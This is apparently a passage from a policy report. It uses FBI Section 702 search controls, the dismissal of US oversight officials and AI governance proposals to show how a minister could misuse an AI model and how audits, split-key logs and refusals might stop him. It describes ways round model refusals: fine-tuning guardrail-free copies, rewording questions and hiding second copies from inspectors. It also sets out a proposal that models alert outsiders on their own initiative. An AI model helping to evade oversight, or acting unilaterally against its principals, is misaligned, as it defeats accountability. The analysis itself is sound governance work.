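| June to August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user includes it |
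| Autumn 2021 | Staff write the reason in their own words |
| March 2022 | The FBI's Deputy Director approves searches about politicians and the press |
| June 2023 | Repeated negligence brings escalating penalties |
| September 2023 | Staff write the reason before the search runs; a lawyer approves every batch |
| April 2024 | A new law requires approval and an audit of every US-person query |

Some of these changes fixed problems with earlier ones. In 2019 staff could pick a reason from a menu, and the court later doubted that a ready-made phrase amounted to a statement of facts. The FBI replaced the menu with a blank text box, but staff filled it in after running the search, and some found ways to open the results without filling it in. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. The FBI closed these gaps by having staff fill in the box before running the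 search.

An FBI employee who is negligent once loses access until they have retrained. After a second case within two years, a lawyer must approve all their searches for between two weeks and a year. A third leads to a review of whether they should keep their access. By November 2024 the FBI had judged more than 800 matters under this system and found negligence in six. It referred one other employee for investigation into whether they had deliberately avoided getting approval for searches about journalists.

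The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, wrote several of these rules into statute and added the strictest ones. It allowed either a supervisor or a lawyer to approve a US-person query, but the FBI chose to accept approval only from lawyers. Staff can skip approval if the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The law also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and required the Justice Department to audit each US-person query within 180 days.

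### One year under the new law

The inspector general examined the first year, from 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025. The auditors had reviewed 9,089 queries that FBI staff labelled as being about Americans, and found that 127 broke the rules:

| What went wrong | Queries |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Search broader than allowed, usually because a limit was missing | 13 |
| Not enough facts to justify the search | 18 |
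| No approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| Written reason missing or too thin | 3 |
| Search about the press without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 |

The overall compliance rate was 98.6 per cent. Only the 68 queries in the first three rows failed the legal standard itself. Staff had too few facts in 18 cases, or about one query in 500. The failure rate was much higher in 2021, when 9.4 per cent of the queries that the auditors reviewed failed the standard, but it had already fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, before the penalties and the new law.

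The inspector general accepted the auditors' decisions behind these figures without independently judging any query, and warned that one good year could not show that the problem was over.

In most of the 68 failures, a lawyer had approved the search, but the agent then misspelled the term or left out a limit such as a range of dates. The FBI's software could not detect these errors because it only required the user to enter the approver's name and the date of approval, while the approval itself was on a separate form. The software also did not stop the 49 searches that no lawyer had approved, 23 of which took place in the first two months of the new rule.

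A signing machine like the one the ministry could use would have prevented most of these mistakes, because it approves only the exact words of a question. FBI staff suggested building the approval form into the software, but the main database was too old to support it.

### The number of searches fell even faster

The FBI's counts of US-person queries run from December to November:

| Year | US-person queries | Change from the year before |
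|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | More than tripled |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Down 96 per cent |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Down 52 per cent |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Down 90 per cent |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Up 34 per cent |

The counting method changed during this period, so published figures disagree. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article that argues for a warrant, gives up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. Those totals include repeated searches for the same term. The newer method counts each term once, which gives a rough idea of how many Americans the FBI searched for. The auditors reviewed 9,089 queries, more than the 5,518 counted for 2024, because the newer method leaves out repeated searches and the two figures cover different months.

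The 2021 total is also a poor baseline because most of that year's increase came from large batches of searches in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure.

Even so, the largest fall came soon after the FBI changed the default setting in 2021. The surveillance court compared three months after the change with three months earlier that year and said the new default was the only apparent explanation for the drop. Staff now had to choose to search the data, though they didn't need anyone's approval, and this ended most of the accidental searches. The ministry could do the same by having its model leave out tax and police files unless a user asks for them.

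Requiring approval for batches also seems to have worked. The auditors traced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021 to batches. After lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, the auditors found only two batch queries that failed the standard. Staff also ran fewer batches, with 51 in the spring of 2022 and five in the spring of 2025, so the rule may have prevented violations partly by making batches too much trouble to run.

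The inspector general said that writing down reasons made staff think about the standard before searching and gave auditors something to check. But the inspector general did not try to measure how much each reform contributed, because so many took effect within a few years.

### Fewer improper searches, or just fewer searches?

Several officials worried that staff had also stopped making searches they should make, and could miss a threat. They spoke of *audit fatigue*. An agent who wanted to search for an American had to complete a long form and wait for a lawyer, and the Justice Department's auditors and the FBI's own audit office might both question him afterwards. Many searches found nothing, and some staff reportedly decided that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Others joked about "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for breaking the rules.

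The evidence for this is weak. No one the inspector general interviewed reported avoiding searches, though several had heard that colleagues did. Nobody had analysed why the number of searches fell. The penalties began in 2023, so they can't explain the steep fall in 2022, but they might have contributed to the 90 per cent drop in 2024.

One mid-sized FBI office's experience suggests that the paperwork need not be so heavy. Since June 2023, the office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches about foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that the lawyers could manage the work and that agents liked having the approval on record.

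The compliance figures can't show how many useful searches the FBI lost, though that would be worth knowing. If the ministry introduced similar rules, it could ask its auditors to check some closed cases for questions that staff should have asked the model but didn't. Otherwise it might take a fall in sensitive queries as proof of success when its investigators had given up asking questions they needed to ask.

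### The searches that nobody counted

The most serious problem came from the *participants filter*, a feature of the FBI's main Section 702 database. An agent looking at a foreign target's messages could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, pick a name and read that person's messages.

Suppose an agent is reading the Istanbul supplier's e-mails. If he types the Boston engineer's address into the search box, the system prompts him to enter whether she is American, why he wants to search for her and who approved it. If he picks her name from the list instead, he can read the same e-mails without entering any of this. The law defines a query as using a term to retrieve communications, which includes picking her name. But the FBI had not treated that as a query, so the software did not require approval or a reason, or record the search for the auditors.

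The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024. They had no access to the database and relied on logs from the FBI, but they sometimes watched staff use the system. They told the court about the filter, spent several months deciding whether using it counted as a query, and had the FBI switch it off in early 2025. Later that year the FBI rebuilt it to prompt staff with the usual questions and record each search, and switched it back on.

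The lawyers thought most of these searches would have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search. This is a reasonable point, since an agent who could already read all the supplier's e-mails gained no access to new ones by selecting the engineer's. But the rules on US-person queries are meant to control searches for one American among thousands of messages. The lawyers also had no record they could use to test their view.

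The 98.6 per cent compliance rate therefore covers only searches that staff labelled as being about Americans. If staff had used the filter for a hypothetical 1,000 searches for Americans that year, all without approval, 1,127 of 10,089 queries would have broken the rules, and the compliance rate would have been about 89 per cent. If the lawyers were right about the filter, the share that failed the legal standard might hardly have changed. Nobody knows how many such searches there were, or how long the filter had been in use before 2024.

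Mislabelled searches were a smaller problem. Auditors checked samples of about 11,000 searches that staff had labelled as not being about Americans, and found 66 that were. One employee following outdated guidance made 37 of these mistakes. Two of the 66 searches were also sensitive enough to need special approval.

In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found that the problem had continued. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites reports in the New York Times and the Washington Post that the FBI had been using another, similar filter without following the 2024 rules. The Justice Department had apparently allowed it this time, and the NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. If so, all three agencies' counts for 2025 are too low. The court's opinion is still secret, so outsiders can't check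 how the tools work or what the court ordered.

An AI model would offer many more ways to make the same mistake. When a ministry official opens a case file, a button might list everyone named in it. The model might look up those people without being asked, to write a better summary. A rule that covered only typed questions would miss both. The ministry would do better to put the check where it stores the records, so that opening a legislator's tax file requires approval whichever button, AI agent or program requests it. Such a check might still have allowed the FBI's filter, because the FBI agent already had access to the messages. The ministry would also need to treat selecting or sorting records by a person's name as a question about that person.

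### Who approves searches about politicians and the press

The FBI has a special rule for searches like the ministry's question about legislators. Its Deputy Director must personally approve a search about an American elected official, candidate, political appointee, political organisation or news organisation, or about a journalist or a prominent member of a political organisation. A senior lawyer must agree too. A lawyer's approval is enough for searches about religious organisations and their prominent members.

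In the year after the new law, staff marked 1,075 searches as sensitive, including some that fell outside the legal categories. None failed the query standard. One employee ran all seven of the searches about the press that never reached the Deputy Director. The employee had described them correctly on the approval form, but the lawyer who approved it didn't remind the employee to get the second approval, and the employee then failed to mark the searches as sensitive in the system.

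Paul Abbate, who was Deputy Director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he read each request closely. He asked whether the search was legal and whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. He turned down several requests, sometimes because of how they would look, though another witness remembered only "two or three" refusals. Some requests waited for weeks or months, though staff thought such searches deserved careful review.

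Nobody could check this account against the FBI's records, because the FBI recorded only the requests it approved. The inspector general recommended recording refusals too, and suggested a simple spreadsheet would do. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without giving Americans more privacy. But an auditor who sees only approved requests can't tell whether the Deputy Director treats requests about both parties alike, so the ministry's query log should include refused requests.

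The law also bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches. According to the FBI, that covers only its Director. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee when he became Deputy Director in March 2025, but the FBI classifies that post as a career one, so he could approve searches about politicians. Bongino declined to be interviewed for the review, which overlapped with only about a month of his tenure, and one witness said he seemed to be handling requests much as Abbate had. There is no evidence that he misused the power. But because the ban depends on how the FBI classifies a job, a leader could comply with it and still give the power to an ally by appointing them to a career post.

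Congress added a different protection for its own members. When the FBI searches using a member's name, it must promptly tell that member and congressional leaders, unless the Director decides that telling them would harm an investigation. The FBI said it had sent no such notices during the year. This rule alerts somebody with a strong interest in objecting, and it does not depend on the approver's judgement. The ministry could use it for legislators, but it could hardly warn every suspect in a criminal case.

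### The case for a warrant

Critics want a judge to approve searches for Americans' messages. Just Security argues that the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral judge and that no number of internal checks can replace one. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the data for an American needs a constitutional justification separate from the one for collecting it. The trial court then ruled that the searches in that case were unconstitutional. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House of Representatives by one vote.

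The government's main practical objection was that so many warrants would overwhelm the courts. This objection was more convincing when the government reported 200,000 searches a year than it is now, with 7,413 reported for 2025. Most proposals would also let the FBI check, before applying for a warrant, whether the American had been in contact with a target. By the government's own statistics, this check would eliminate 62 to 98 per cent of applications. At the 2025 count, that would leave roughly 150 to 2,800 applications a year, plus an unknown number for filter searches.

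According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the government also defends Section 702 as a whole by saying that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the law. This is a strong argument for collecting the data but a weak one against a warrant, because the agencies could still collect it and read foreigners' messages with a warrant rule in place. Opponents of a warrant also argue that the fall in searches shows the 2024 reforms are working, but nobody counted the searches made with the filter, which weakens their argument.

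The standard of proof is a harder problem for the critics. For foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the United States, the government normally has to show *probable cause*, or good reason to believe, that its target is a foreign power or someone acting for one. Suppose the FBI learns that foreign hackers are attacking American power companies and wants to search the hackers' messages for the victims' names. It could not meet that standard, because it has no reason to think the victims are foreign agents. The proposals include exceptions for security needs. If Congress drew them narrowly, victims might not be warned, but wide exceptions could cover many of the searches that critics object to.

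Just Security argues that a warrant would also end audit fatigue, because an agent with a weak case would risk only a judge's refusal. A warrant might reduce agents' fear of penalties but probably not their paperwork, because an application to the surveillance court needs a sworn statement of facts and the Attorney General's approval.

A warrant requirement would not have solved the filter problem by itself, because staff who didn't think they were making a query would not have asked a judge for permission. The FBI had also ignored a narrower rule of this kind. From 2018, the law required staff to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021, according to the inspector general, the FBI had never asked for one, although the auditors had reported several cases in which it should have.

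The case for having a judge approve searches about politicians and journalists still seems strong. These searches are rare, staff already accept long delays for them, and the approver's independence matters most there. Warrants are poorly suited to searches for hacking victims, and a fast internal approval with a complete log may protect those people well enough.

### The law has lapsed, but the searches can continue

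Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 and is no longer in force. A Senate vote to move towards an extension had failed on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined Democrats against it (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support partly to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on housing finance, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

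Collection continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, which the Brennan Center calculates will last until 17 March 2027. The old law still applies to activities under the certification, and the court still supervises them. The requirement to audit every US-person query was due to end by April 2026, but the inspector general had recommended continuing the audits, and the FBI had said it would keep working with the auditors to review every such query.

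In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long opposed the searches, refused to support this without major reforms. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A coalition of 27 groups objected in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) because the next Congress would be more likely to add a warrant requirement.

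Negotiators had still not settled the question in early December. The competing bills before Congress include one that would restore Section 702 unchanged and another that would require a warrant to search the data for information about Americans. If Congress passes neither before the certification expires, the agencies will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

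## When the person asking also controls the rules

A court and Congress wrote part of the FBI's search rules, so nobody at the Bureau could simply cancel them. A minister whose own department writes the rules for its model has more freedom. Suppose he wants to know which police officers would refuse an unlawful order. The rules require the legal office to approve such a question, the system to log it and an inspector to audit the log. The minister could get round them in several ways:

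- exempt his private office from prior approval, on grounds of national security
- move the head of the legal office to another post and appoint someone more helpful
- have an administrator turn off logging for his account, to prevent leaks
- have engineers fine-tune a private copy of the model, which the rules don't mention

There can be a good reason for each of these steps. If the minister suspects corruption in the police, he may want to keep his questions from lawyers who work with the suspects every day. A ban on all exemptions would therefore be hard to maintain. The ministry could more easily forbid people to exempt themselves, but this works only if the person who grants exemptions can refuse the minister without losing her job.

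Leaders may also claim control of the records. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes an American president's official papers public property. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that in October 2026 appeals judges pressed a government lawyer about the White House's attempt to do away with the Act, and looked for some limit on the president's authority over his work documents. A leader who may dispose of his official papers could presumably also dispose of the log of his queries to the model.

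### Dismissing the overseers

In 2014, the five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the law did not authorise the NSA's phone-records programme. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official told two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or be fired. Trump had nominated both in his first term, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and he dismissed them along with a third Democrat. That left one member, and the board needs a quorum of three to make decisions.

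LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the government had fired them only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how it treated privacy. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had earlier presided over the surveillance court, ruled for them. He wrote that an unlimited power of dismissal would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reported. The White House maintained that the Constitution lets a president remove anyone who exercises his executive authority, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

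In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), an appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order. It thought the government would probably win, because the law that created the board did not clearly limit dismissals. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

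On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in that case, by six votes to three, that Congress may not protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service expects the reasoning to apply to dozens of other commissions that make binding rules, judge cases or sue in the government's name (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history.

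The privacy board reviews the government's own conduct and has no such powers over private companies, so its former members can still argue that *Slaughter* doesn't cover them. They would also have to persuade the court that Congress meant to protect them without writing it down. Their case still seemed undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board. A few days later, Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that a panel of the same court was weighing dismissals at two little-known boards.

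Because of the delay, part of the case is already settled. No ruling can now give Felten back his seat, because his term had ended and the law let him stay on until January 2026 at the latest.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American government departments, had clearer protection. A president may dismiss one, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 without doing either. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that it was "obvious" he had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

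The choice of replacements may matter more than the dismissals. The president also replaced the acting heads of three inspectors' offices, which the law allows. The acting head at the Education Department had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. The Senate confirmed a new inspector general for Veterans Affairs who had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would now oversee. A ministry that filled its inspector's post this way could truthfully report that somebody audits every log, even though the auditor might not be independent.

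The dismissals show that a leader can remove overseers in days, while courts may take years to decide whether he was allowed to. None of this shows that the president wanted to hide a search, or that one followed. The White House described the inspectors as partisans who had abused the justice system. Some oversight also continued, and the Justice Department's inspector general, who was not among the 17, published the review of the FBI's searches later that year.

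The democratic argument for this power is that voters elect a president and can remove him, but they can't remove a board member who obstructs his programme. The majority in *Slaughter* reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, so anyone who wields it must answer to him. The argument is weaker for a body that only inspects and reports, because voters can judge a leader only on what they find out about him.

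The Congressional Research Service lists some protections that Congress could still enact, including requiring a quorum before a commission acts, or a majority large enough that at least one member from the minority party must agree. The case of the privacy board suggests that a ministry should require a quorum for approving queries but not for auditing them. A minister who dismisses the members of the approving body gets no answers, because nobody can approve anything without a quorum. If audits also needed a quorum, the minister could stop them by dismissing auditors. Even one remaining auditor should therefore be able to go on reading the log and publishing what she finds.

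The 30 days' notice could also work better if the software enforced it. The ministry's system could keep a new approver or an exemption from taking effect until 30 days after parliament had received notice. The minister could still make the change, but he would have to make it openly and wait.

### A model that refuses its own maker

A minister can't punish a model for refusing him by transferring it to a remote post, as he might an official. Forethought therefore recommends that developers write a rule against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The rule would apply to requests from anyone, including the developer's own executives.

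The wording has to specify which instructions take priority. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on what to do when the two conflict. The robots obey some illegal orders. The ministry's model could have the same problem if its system prompt told it both to respect the law and to assist the minister.

AI companies have already put some of this in writing. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. In 2025 OpenAI added a ban on using its models for persecution or mass surveillance to the Model Spec, its equivalent document. Only testing can show how reliably the models follow these rules.

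The obvious way around such a rule is to use a version of the model that doesn't follow it. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, and the company has acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A version without guardrails would answer the question about the officers, and an engineer with access to the weights could fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

Forethought suggests hashing a model's weights as soon as training ends and keeping copies of this digital fingerprint in several safe places. An outside inspector could later use it to check that the model on the ministry's machines was still the one that had been tested. But she could check only the machines she knew about, so she would miss a second copy in another building.

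Even so, a model that refuses makes the minister's task harder. Instead of getting the list alone in a minute, he needs an engineer to alter the model, somebody to provide the machines and probably an administrator to connect the personnel files. Each of them would know that something unusual was happening, and could say no or tell someone.

A model also has to recognise what it should refuse. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may show only over many sessions. The model would probably refuse to name officers who would disobey an unlawful order, but it would probably answer if the minister asked who has a record of disputing instructions. Forethought therefore also wants companies to review logged activity over time, alongside the user's role and duties.

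A more basic objection is that a machine would be overruling an elected official. Judges should decide whether the government may postpone an election during a flood, and reasonable lawyers may disagree about the answer. If the model refuses to discuss the options on the grounds that they are illegitimate, the company that trained it has in effect given a constitutional opinion that nobody can appeal. A government might also face such a refusal in the middle of an emergency.

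The usual reply is that refusing an order differs from overruling the person who gave it. A civil servant may decline an unlawful order, but the minister still has all his legal powers and can ask somebody else.

This reply holds only while there is somebody else to ask, so it weakens as a ministry comes to depend on its model and loses the staff who once did the work. It also works better for narrow rules than for broad ones. Few people would defend a minister's right to have the model list officers who would refuse *unlawful* orders, but a rule against "harming democracy" would leave the model to settle ordinary political disputes.

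Forethought would go further and have the model alert independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. Alerting is riskier than refusing, because a mistaken alert could expose a lawful secret investigation and can't be taken back. Until models rarely make such mistakes, it seems safer for the model to refuse and for a human auditor to find the refusal in the log.

### Reports to regulators and outside audits

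Several laws now require AI companies to disclose how they use their own models. Delaney and colleagues compare three sets of rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical on this point, and both require large developers to publish a plan that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers should also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the laws set no minimum standard for the plan.

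The European Union's code of practice binds only companies that have signed it, though others must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must protect against insider threats and tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Delaney and colleagues think it is less clear how far the rules apply to purely internal use.

These duties would miss much of the misuse that matters here. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. If a chief executive asked the company's best model which regulators have hidden debts, the harm would fall far below that threshold. The American laws apply to developers, so a ministry that runs a model it bought or downloaded would need rules of its own.

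Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report, which would deal with insiders under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation:

| Heading | What the company would report | What it could miss about a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Help with political planning, which these tests don't measure |
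| Motive | Background checks, security violations, how managers handle worrying behaviour | Nobody may be in a position to vet the founder |
| Opportunity | Who has which kind of access, what the company logs, which operations need several people's approval | One exempt account looks like any other in a total |

The third column is a criticism of the proposal, which mostly deals with employees and contractors acting against their company. A regulator could fill part of this gap by requiring a list of every exemption from the access rules, naming who granted and who received each one.

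A company would send the regulator the part of its report about insiders in a confidential annex, because describing its monitoring would help people evade it. The company would have 14 days to send an update if a change undermined its argument that internal use was safe. Each report would also have to include the best arguments against its own conclusions. Anthropic made an admission of this kind in February 2026, when it wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved.

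Self-reporting is weak when the chief executive is the insider, because the people who write the report work for him. Confidentiality creates a similar problem in government. If the head of government is misusing a model and the regulator answers to him, the confidential annex goes only to his own subordinates. Sending a copy to a second body, such as a legislative committee, would help, but the annex could then leak from there too.

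Outside auditors could check a company's account against its systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want such audits to cover internal use and company decision-making as well as products. They describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. If they are right, no auditor today could guarantee that a chief executive has no hidden, unlogged channel to the model.

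Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

A company can also employ its own auditors and have them report directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say such a team could examine, among other things, the controls on overriding safety rules. They rate such reviews as cheaper than testing models, and the findings stay valid for longer because a company's chain of authority changes less often than its models. They also cite a warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the board can't refuse the founder anything, it won't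 act on an auditor's report about him.

Existing outside checks are much narrower. Gomez and colleagues report that, at the end of 2025, AI companies commissioned groups such as METR to test particular models for dangerous abilities, but there was little evidence that anyone outside examined how a company as a whole controls its risks. These checks mostly did not cover internal use of models before release. Brundage and colleagues add that companies can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. One useful test of a fuller audit is whether the auditor may see the accounts and exemptions of the most senior executives. Such audits would cover only the companies, so officials who use their models would need a separate check.

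### Letting rivals ask too

Opposition parties, courts and auditors could have the same right as the minister to use the model. Forethought proposes that AI developers share dangerous abilities with auditors, public AI safety institutes and representatives of more than one branch of government, and that several parties monitor their use. For strategic advice too disruptive to publish, it would extend access to all political parties and even foreign governments.

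Giving the opposition access to the same model would work best for questions such as how to postpone the election, where the law is public and the minister's advantage is a better model. If he learns of an obscure combination of emergency powers, the opposition could ask the model how a court might strike it down. Both sides would get equally good advice, and neither would gain access to anyone's records.

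It works badly for the question about police officers, because it would only give the list to more people. For personal records, the ministry could instead give its rivals a right to find out what has been asked. A parliamentary committee could search the query log, with officers' names hidden, to learn whether anybody had asked for predictions of loyalty, which office had asked and how many officers the answer covered. The committee could then demand an explanation without seeing the list.

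A minister would object that his opponents would use this right to embarrass him, for example by leaking the existence of a corruption inquiry or presenting a routine personnel search as a purge. Committees that oversee intelligence agencies face the same temptation, and governments manage it by limiting membership, swearing members to secrecy and delaying access to open cases. Some leaks would still happen, but that risk seems easier to justify for questions about police loyalty than for every search in a criminal case.

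Because the ministry runs the machines, it could also make formally equal access unequal in practice by giving the committee an older model, a slower service or a system prompt that discourages criticism. The committee could test for this by having an auditor send the same questions through the committee's account and the minister's. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor would have to compare many answers before concluding that one side was getting worse service.

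### Controls that need two parties to remove

All these remedies fail if the leader can cancel them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. But it argues that he can't remove some of them alone, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces through its software, and that others become harder to remove once they are cheap, familiar and well justified. It also thinks some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

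If the ministry splits the key to its sealed log among custodians from different institutions, the arrangement can resist dismissals. Suppose *n* custodians hold shares of the key, and any *t* of them can open the log. A person who controls *a* of the custodians can open it alone if *a* ≥ *t*, and can stop everyone else from opening it if *a* > *n* − *t*. To prevent both, nobody should control more than the smaller of *t* − 1 and *n* − *t*. With five custodians and a threshold of three, the limit is two, so the minister could appoint two, parliament two and the courts one. Raising the threshold to four lowers the limit to one, because anybody with two custodians could then block the rest.

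If a custodian keeps her share outside the ministry, the minister can't transfer it to a successor by dismissing her. The successor can't help open the lock until enough existing custodians agree to issue new shares. If the minister dismisses three of the five custodians, the remaining two can't open the lock, so he loses access too.

The lock protects something only if no unlocked copy exists. Personnel officers use police files every day, so a minister who can't open the model's copy could have someone load the originals into another model. Split custody is better suited to things an institution rarely needs, such as the weights of a version without guardrails. A determined minister might also pressure the custodians, but he would have to do so in more than one institution, and any of them could make the pressure public.

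A contract can divide control in a similar way. Forethought considers contracts between AI companies and governments especially promising because they are fairly easy to introduce and could give each side a veto over the most dangerous uses. The ministry's contract could require filters and logging on every account unless both the supplier and parliament's audit office agree to an exception. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon already leaves the company in control of its filters. But a government may penalize a supplier for insisting on its terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A contract also can't stop a ministry from switching to a model it can download.

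Finally, somebody has to carry out the leader's exemption, and that person can report it. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report serious dangers. Forethought wants wider protection, with secure channels and safeguards against retaliation. If the minister tells the administrator to turn off his log, the protection does little to help her if she can report only to an inspector he appointed. She needs at least two places to report, such as a court and a parliamentary committee, so that he can't close both.

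People in power might accept such limits because they don't know who will hold power next. A governing party that expects to lose an election someday has reason to restrict what its successor may ask the model. So the best time to adopt these controls is probably well before anyone wants to break them, while either side could still win.

### Who would refuse an unlawful order?

The remedies would affect the minister's question about police officers in different ways:

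| Remedy | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Exists in published rules for some companies' general models | Probably stops the direct wording; fails if he has a guardrail-free version |
| Reports to regulators | Exist for large AI companies; the annex on insiders is a proposal | None, unless the law also covers ministries |
| Outside auditors | Narrow tests of models exist; fuller audits of companies are a proposal | None, unless the ministry has its own |
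| Rivals' right to search the log | Proposed | Could reveal that he asked |
| Split custody of guardrail-free weights | Proposed | Stops him from using that version alone |
| Limits in contracts | Exist in some military contracts | Could keep his filters and log switched on |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exists for some company employees | Helps whoever he tells to make the exception |

A minister may need to know which officers are corrupt, violent or unfit for a dangerous posting, but a lawful government has no reason to ask directly who would disobey an *unlawful* order. The ministry could therefore forbid that question without giving anyone the authority to approve it. With no approver to ask or replace, the minister would have to change the rule itself, after a month's notice to parliament.

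The reworded question is harder to stop, since a personnel department may properly ask who has a record of disputing instructions. An approver might well allow it, the model would answer, and the log would show an ordinary search. The misuse would appear only later, when the ministry moved the officers to remote posts. An auditor could catch it by comparing the names in the model's answers with the list of transfers. If 28 of the 30 officers sent to distant stations that spring had appeared in a single answer to the minister's office, the auditor would have good reason to ask why. She could do this only if the log still existed and the minister had not already replaced her.
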